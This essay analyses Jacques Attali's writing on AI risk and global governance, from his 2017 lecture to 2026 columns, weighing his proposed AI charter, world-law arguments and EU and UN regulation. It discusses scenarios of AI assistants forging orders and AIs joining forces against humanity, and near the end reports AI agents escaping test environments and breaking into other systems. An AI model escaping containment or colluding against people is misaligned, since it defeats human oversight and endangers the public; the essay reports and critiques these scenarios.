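The column then turns from the program Attali had tried to ones that did not exist. A later version, "number 25 perhaps", would let anyone produce novels, films and software at will. People could also ask it to invent programs that would create even more inventive ones. Everyone would have an AI assistant, and the rich would have better ones. These assistants would start to act on their own initiative. They could write emails in the style of their owner or a head of government, and so give orders, reveal secrets or declare embargoes. As they multiplied, they could cause enormous disorder. Finally, AIs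 might join forces against humans, or against humanity in general.

Forged orders are the most plausible of these dangers and the most direct threat to democracy, since citizens and officials have to know whether a command comes from the person they elected. A human fraudster with a chatbot could forge one. The last step, in which machines combine against people, would require much more, and Attali gives no reason why they would want to do so. The column is less convincing on this point than his 2017 lecture, which at least offered self-preservation as a motive.

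Some of what Attali described has happened sooner than "number 25" suggests. AI agents now routinely write software, and several can share a task without a person approving each step. This supports his claim that AIs can combine and take initiatives, but it isn't evidence that they want to harm people, let alone humanity.

### Did he change his mind?

Attali warned in both 2017 and 2023 that AI could turn against people, but he came to see the danger as closer. In 2017 he thought machines were still very far from matching the human brain in the tasks that mattered most to him. By March 2023 he considered the dangers "much more imminent than we think".

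Attali could have reached his later view without giving up his earlier one. In 2017 he called the risk overestimated only if people could unplug the system, which is easy to imagine with a single robot. The assistants of 2023 work in millions of mailboxes and can create more software, so there is no single system to unplug. By his own test, the risk would no longer be overestimated. He doesn't make this argument himself, but it would explain the shift better than a sudden change of mind.

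The undated column on Attali's website, probably posted after the March 2023 column, suggests that his alarm about AI hasn't grown steadily. In it he mocks the fashion for saying that AI will change history more than any earlier invention, and lists fire, the wheel, printing and the steam engine among its rivals. AI, he writes, "is like a hammer", which people can use to build or to destroy. But a hammer doesn't take initiatives or join forces with other hammers, so if this column is the later one, he had dropped his most frightening claim about AI within a few years, or at least set it aside. The comparison doesn't fit the rest of the column either, because he still warns of AI joined to automated biology, with machines acting without human intervention.

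Attali's 2026 remark that AI "seems out of control" is weaker evidence of his views than it looks. It appears in a list of reasons for despair, alongside the climate, the loss of species and war on Europe's borders, which he introduces with the words "there are moments when everything seems lost". He is setting a mood, and he doesn't explain what AI has done or who has lost control of it. But it is significant that he mentions AI and the climate in the same sentence, because in 2017 he complained that AI was taking attention away from climate change.

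## What does Attali want done about AI, and would it work?

Attali wants binding rules on AI that apply to every country and company. In March 2023 he called for a worldwide charter forbidding AI to harm people, backed by a planetary rule of law. In the undated column that compares AI to a hammer, he also proposes a way to judge each use of AI. He first developed most of these ideas for other purposes, and some fit AI better than others.

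### A charter based on science fiction

In March 2023, Attali proposed a charter that would recognise the hopes AI offers and prohibit AI systems from harming "their human authors". He credited the idea to Isaac Asimov but predicted that it would not be adopted: "Naturally, we will not do this." He wrote that humanity had not done this effectively for taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering either.

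He had already made the proposal in his 2017 Geneva lecture. According to Digital Watch, he asked the international community for a charter of rights and responsibilities relating to AI, and said Asimov's rules were a good basis but not precise enough. He left out that reservation in 2023.

Asimov set out his laws in the short story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with protecting or obeying people. In the story, a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers made its drive to protect itself unusually strong, so obedience and self-protection balance, and it runs in circles around the pool. Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* acknowledges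 that such contradictions can paralyse a robot but still treats the laws as a useful starting point.

Asimov's laws also conflict with Attali's views. He said in 2017 that AI must never acquire a survival instinct, but a robot that must protect its own existence has one. A robot that must prevent all harm would have to take away its owner's cigarettes, and Attali has warned since 1981 against machines that police people's health. His 2023 version is better on this point because it only forbids AI to do harm. But in the 2017 lecture he also suggested using AI to deter our worst impulses, which comes close to the policing he fears.

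Critics can object that "harm" is too vague to build into a system, because no engineer can turn the word into a formula that settles hard cases. A surgical robot cuts people open to treat them, and a program that refuses someone a loan harms the applicant but may protect the bank's savers.

The charter's vagueness is defensible because a charter is a law, and laws have always used vague words. Judges decide case by case whether a driver took "reasonable care", and they could do the same for a company that releases an AI system. Developers can also train language models on principles written in ordinary language, although this makes good conduct more likely without guaranteeing it. So the charter makes more sense as a duty on companies, with penalties, than as a command to machines.

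Even then, someone would have to decide whom the charter protects. The phrase "their human authors", read literally, covers only the people who made the AI. In a 2026 column on robots, Attali describes autonomous drones that neutralised Russian infantry units without putting any Ukrainian soldiers at risk. A charter protecting all human beings would ban those drones, but one protecting only their makers would allow them. Attali supports arming Ukraine, and he doesn't say which charter he wants.

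### A world market without world law

Attali made his general case for world law in *Demain, qui gouvernera le monde ?* ("Tomorrow, who will govern the world?", 2011). He answers that probably nobody will, which he considers the worst outcome. He argues that a market can't work properly without the rule of law, that law needs a state to apply it, and that a state lasts only if it is truly democratic. He concludes that a world market needs a democratic world government, and he expects one to exist some day, either after a disaster or instead of one.

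In *Tomorrow, Who Will Govern the World*, an interview about Attali's book, Nothias asked how politicians had reacted to it. Attali said they resist anything global because they think it reduces their power. He argued that by refusing to share power with world institutions, they give it to the market instead, and that a world market without world law is "necessarily a criminal market".

In *A war economy at the service of an economy of life*, Attali (2022) applied this reasoning to the big technology platforms. China's leaders had brought their own companies under control, and he thought democracies still could, but he expected the companies to escape the reach of states before long, as in his hyperempire. He didn't mention AI there, but he made that connection himself in the March 2023 column, where he wrote that only a planetary rule of law might make the charter possible.

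The claim that markets need law fits AI well, because a developer that dislikes one country's rules can train its model in another and sell access over the internet. The claim that law needs a state is weaker. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and used trade restrictions to press others to join, without a world government. The claim about democracy is historically wrong, since the Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six hundred years without it. But a case for regulating AI needs only common rules that governments enforce together, and Attali's argument supports those.

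The book ends with ten proposals, which Anthony Judge lists in a critical commentary, Laetus in Praesens' *Tomorrow, Who Will Govern the World?* (2011). Several are general, such as respecting existing international law, developing federations and watching for threats. Others concern institutions, such as merging the UN Security Council with the G20, a group of large economies, and creating a chamber for sustainable development and an alliance of democracies. Attali also wants dependable funding for world governance, and in the interview he favours taxes on carbon, financial transactions and tobacco. He also proposes an "Estates General of the World", an online forum where citizens everywhere would exchange opinions.

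Judge noticed that Attali's survey of the bodies that govern the world omits multinational corporations. This is a serious gap for AI, because private companies build the leading models and a merged Security Council would include only governments.

### Unattainable, or too powerful?

Few people who study international politics expect a world government soon. In *Le problème de la gouvernance et l'avenir du système international*, the French international relations scholar de Montbrial (2023) told the Académie des sciences morales et politiques that behind the façades, world politics involves many particular interests and very few universal values. The Security Council merger would be difficult because it would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members, who hold vetoes, would have to ratify.

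Attali largely agrees, and in the interview he explained why by discussing the pact of 1291, in which three Swiss communities promised one another military aid, kept their self-government and agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. The Habsburgs were their common enemy, but "the world is not threatened by Martians", Attali said, and he suggested economic crime as the threat that should unite humanity. A hostile AI would fit his theory much better, because it would threaten every country at once. But people have to believe in a threat before they unite against it, and in March 2023 he was describing machines that did not yet exist.

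The best reply to those who call this impossible is that partial agreements can do a lot of good. Attali is too gloomy about two of his three examples, nuclear weapons and taxation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and treaties and inspections are part of the reason. On taxation, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. In January 2026 they exempted American groups from the main provisions, so the agreement is weaker but still better than nothing. Attali's gloom is more justified on genetic engineering, because there is still no binding worldwide treaty on altering human embryos.

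One of Attali's proposals is "mini-lateralism", in which willing countries start with one project instead of waiting for everyone. He told Nothias that Jean Monnet, a founder of the European Union, had started with coal and steel because countries needed them to make cannons. The equivalent for AI would be advanced chips and the data centres that use them. In his December 2026 column, Attali lists both among the things robots will need, though he doesn't propose pooling them. Inspectors can count data centres, and the United States and China have most of the big ones, so an agreement between those two would cover much of the problem. It wouldn't cover models that people have already downloaded, which anyone can copy.

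World government might also succeed and become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism". People can flee a national dictatorship but not a worldwide one, and AI would make it easier for such a government to watch everybody.

Some of Attali's other ideas strengthen this worry. In the 2022 article, he wants mechanisms that constrain elections to protect future generations. Unborn people can't say what they want, so officials would have to speak for them, perhaps against the living majority. He also wants a "forced march" out of industries that, by his own account, make up most of market production.

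Attali accepts that world rule would be dangerous if people didn't want it, which is why he proposed the Estates General. But an online forum is a weak safeguard, since the people who post most are not an electorate. A better safeguard would be to limit the central body's powers, as the Swiss pact did. A world body for AI could have a few listed powers, such as inspecting the largest data centres and publishing the results, while countries kept their own courts, police and armies.

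A body that limited would be hard to turn into a tyranny, but it also couldn't stop a superpower determined to build a dangerous system. Attali can reasonably answer that doing without world institutions is also risky, because power over AI then stays with whoever already has it, including large companies that nobody elected. In *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, the legal scholar Bradford (2026) describes these companies gaining unprecedented power that states have to reckon with.

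### From the positive economy to the economy of life

Attali's test for uses of AI comes from his work on economics. In September 2012 his organisation PlaNet Finance held the first LH Forum, on what he calls the positive economy, in Le Havre. Planet Finance's *LH Forum 2012* (2012) reports that more than 1,200 people took part over two days and that President Hollande had asked for a report on the subject.

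*Pour une économie positive* (Attali, 2013), the report of Attali's working group, defines the positive economy as all organisations that produce goods or services and want to be useful to the next generations. It rejects zero growth and calls for investment to change what the economy produces. Its 45 proposals include a French council for the long term, a world environmental court and a new legal definition of the company. France partly adopted the last idea in 2019, when it amended its civil code to require companies to consider the social and environmental effects of their business.

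The report's moral argument begins with a joke it attributes to Groucho Marx, who asked what future generations had ever done for him. Attali answers by imagining that no more children are born. Twenty years later, about a quarter of the people now alive have died, the last young people are starting work, and schools and universities are closing. The workforce then shrinks until nobody can pay for pensions or run public services. Savings lose their purpose because there is nobody to leave them to. Attali concludes that altruism towards our descendants is rational because each generation depends on the next.

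The thought experiment shows that we need successors, but not that each person gains by making sacrifices for them, which is the difficulty with AI. Suppose two companies are developing the same system. If both take time over safety, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 2. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful one gains 1. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are careful than if both rush. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 2013 report cites it as evidence that cooperation can be the best choice for everyone, though only under certain conditions.

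A law can create those conditions. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that rushes, being careful becomes the better choice for both. The working group similarly wrote that only the law could restore the long term in the economy in general. Self-interest would make the companies careful without a penalty if they believed that rushing would probably destroy them too, but many developers don't believe that.

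Attali used the thought experiment to argue for less debt and carbon-free energy. According to Digital Watch, he said in the 2017 lecture that people could teach AI morals and that AI could in turn encourage people to behave altruistically.

By 2020, in *L'économie de la vie*, Attali was sorting industries by whether they protect life. Jehin explains in a review of the book that Attali wants the new economy to come with a political system that protects life, guarantees social justice and considers future generations. In the 2022 article, the economy of life includes health, food, education, research, clean energy and defence. The economy of death includes fossil fuels, artificial sugars and other drugs, and the many industries that rely on them.

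Classifying whole industries is a poor way to judge AI, though. *Pour une économie de la vie* lists digital technology and biotechnology among the life-protecting sectors, but in the hammer column Attali says the worst danger may come from combining them. Defence causes a similar problem, because an autonomous weapon that protects a country belongs to the economy of life even if a charter against harming people would forbid it.

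### The test applied to one model

In the hammer column, Attali avoids part of this problem by judging uses instead of industries. AI that helps cure, educate, manage scarce water or make democracy work better serves the economy of life. AI that helps companies extract more coal and oil, or design more addictive drugs, foods and games, serves the economy of death. He wants transparency at every stage and "competent checks and balances", and he doesn't want the decision left to optimistic technologists, the companies that employ them or the investors who profit.

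A general model might be able to read scientific papers, propose new molecules and analyse geological surveys. A hospital laboratory could use it to look for an antibiotic, a food company to find a sweetener that keeps customers eating, and an oil company to get more out of an old field. Attali's test is clear in each case. He would encourage the hospital's use and oppose the other two.

But the test does not settle whether the developer should be allowed to release the model. Attali offers no way to weigh, say, 95 per cent medical work against 5 per cent work for oil companies, and nobody knows the proportions before release anyway. The developer also cannot simply remove the harmful abilities, because knowledge of how molecules act on the brain can help with both painkillers and addictive drugs, and some molecules, such as opioids, are both.

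Attali could reply that drug law works in much the same way. Morphine is legal in a hospital and illegal on a street corner, so nobody has to judge morphine in general. A developer could likewise check its customers, refuse some requests and let outside inspectors examine its records. This would work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it would fail for one that people can download, since nobody sees what they do with it. It also wouldn't address the danger that worried Attali most in March 2023, an AI that acts on its own initiative, because such an AI has no customer whose purpose an inspector could judge.

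Someone would also have to apply the test, and Attali doesn't say who. Reasonable people disagree about the difficult cases, such as a video game that some players enjoy and others can't stop playing. His column about a gathering in Le Havre makes it harder to guess how strict he would be. In it, he contrasted the participants, who were explaining what they did to improve the environment, with people in Paris devoted to a precautionary principle that was "too often obscurantist". But a charter would also be a precaution if it restrained AI before it had done the harm he fears.

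### What exists at the end of 2026

Other prominent people now make demands like Attali's. Euronews' *Le chef des droits de l'ONU alerte* (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September 2026 for global guardrails, independent checks and limits on advanced AI. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, reject the claims that AI moves too fast for governments to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves.

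The European Union has come closest to what Attali wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

European law also covers the model itself, which Attali's test does not. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their customers plan to do. But an oil company may use AI to find more oil, and the law exempts military uses, including drones like those in Ukraine.

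The Commission has hardly tested these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such tests.

This law supports Attali's view, in the 2022 article, that Europe is testing what could one day become a system of world governance. Twenty-seven countries apply the same rules to the same companies without forming a single state. Those rules can spread, because a company may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe. Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". But a company can keep its best model out of Europe, and then the Commission has much less power over it.

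The United Nations covers the whole world but can't order anyone to do anything. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which reports on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss them. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could supply the shared evidence that any treaty would need, but it can't inspect a company or stop a model.

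The American government has shown it can do the second of those things when it chooses. In June 2026 it banned non-US citizens from using Anthropic's software. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Robert Schuman Foundation called the ban ineffective and saw it as a way to monopolise AI for military purposes. The foundation wanted international consultation at the highest level instead. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

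In an August 2026 column, Attali asked for mass training and a global competition policy to match the scale of corporate mega-mergers, but did not mention a charter. In his 2026 column on robots, the best future he describes is an "augmented democracy" that shares the gains from machines through taxes, shared ownership, a basic income and shorter working hours. This would require immediate regulation of companies more powerful than most states, and global governance of AI, neuroscience and robotics. He finds that difficult to imagine in a world he calls "blind, narcissistic, and divided".
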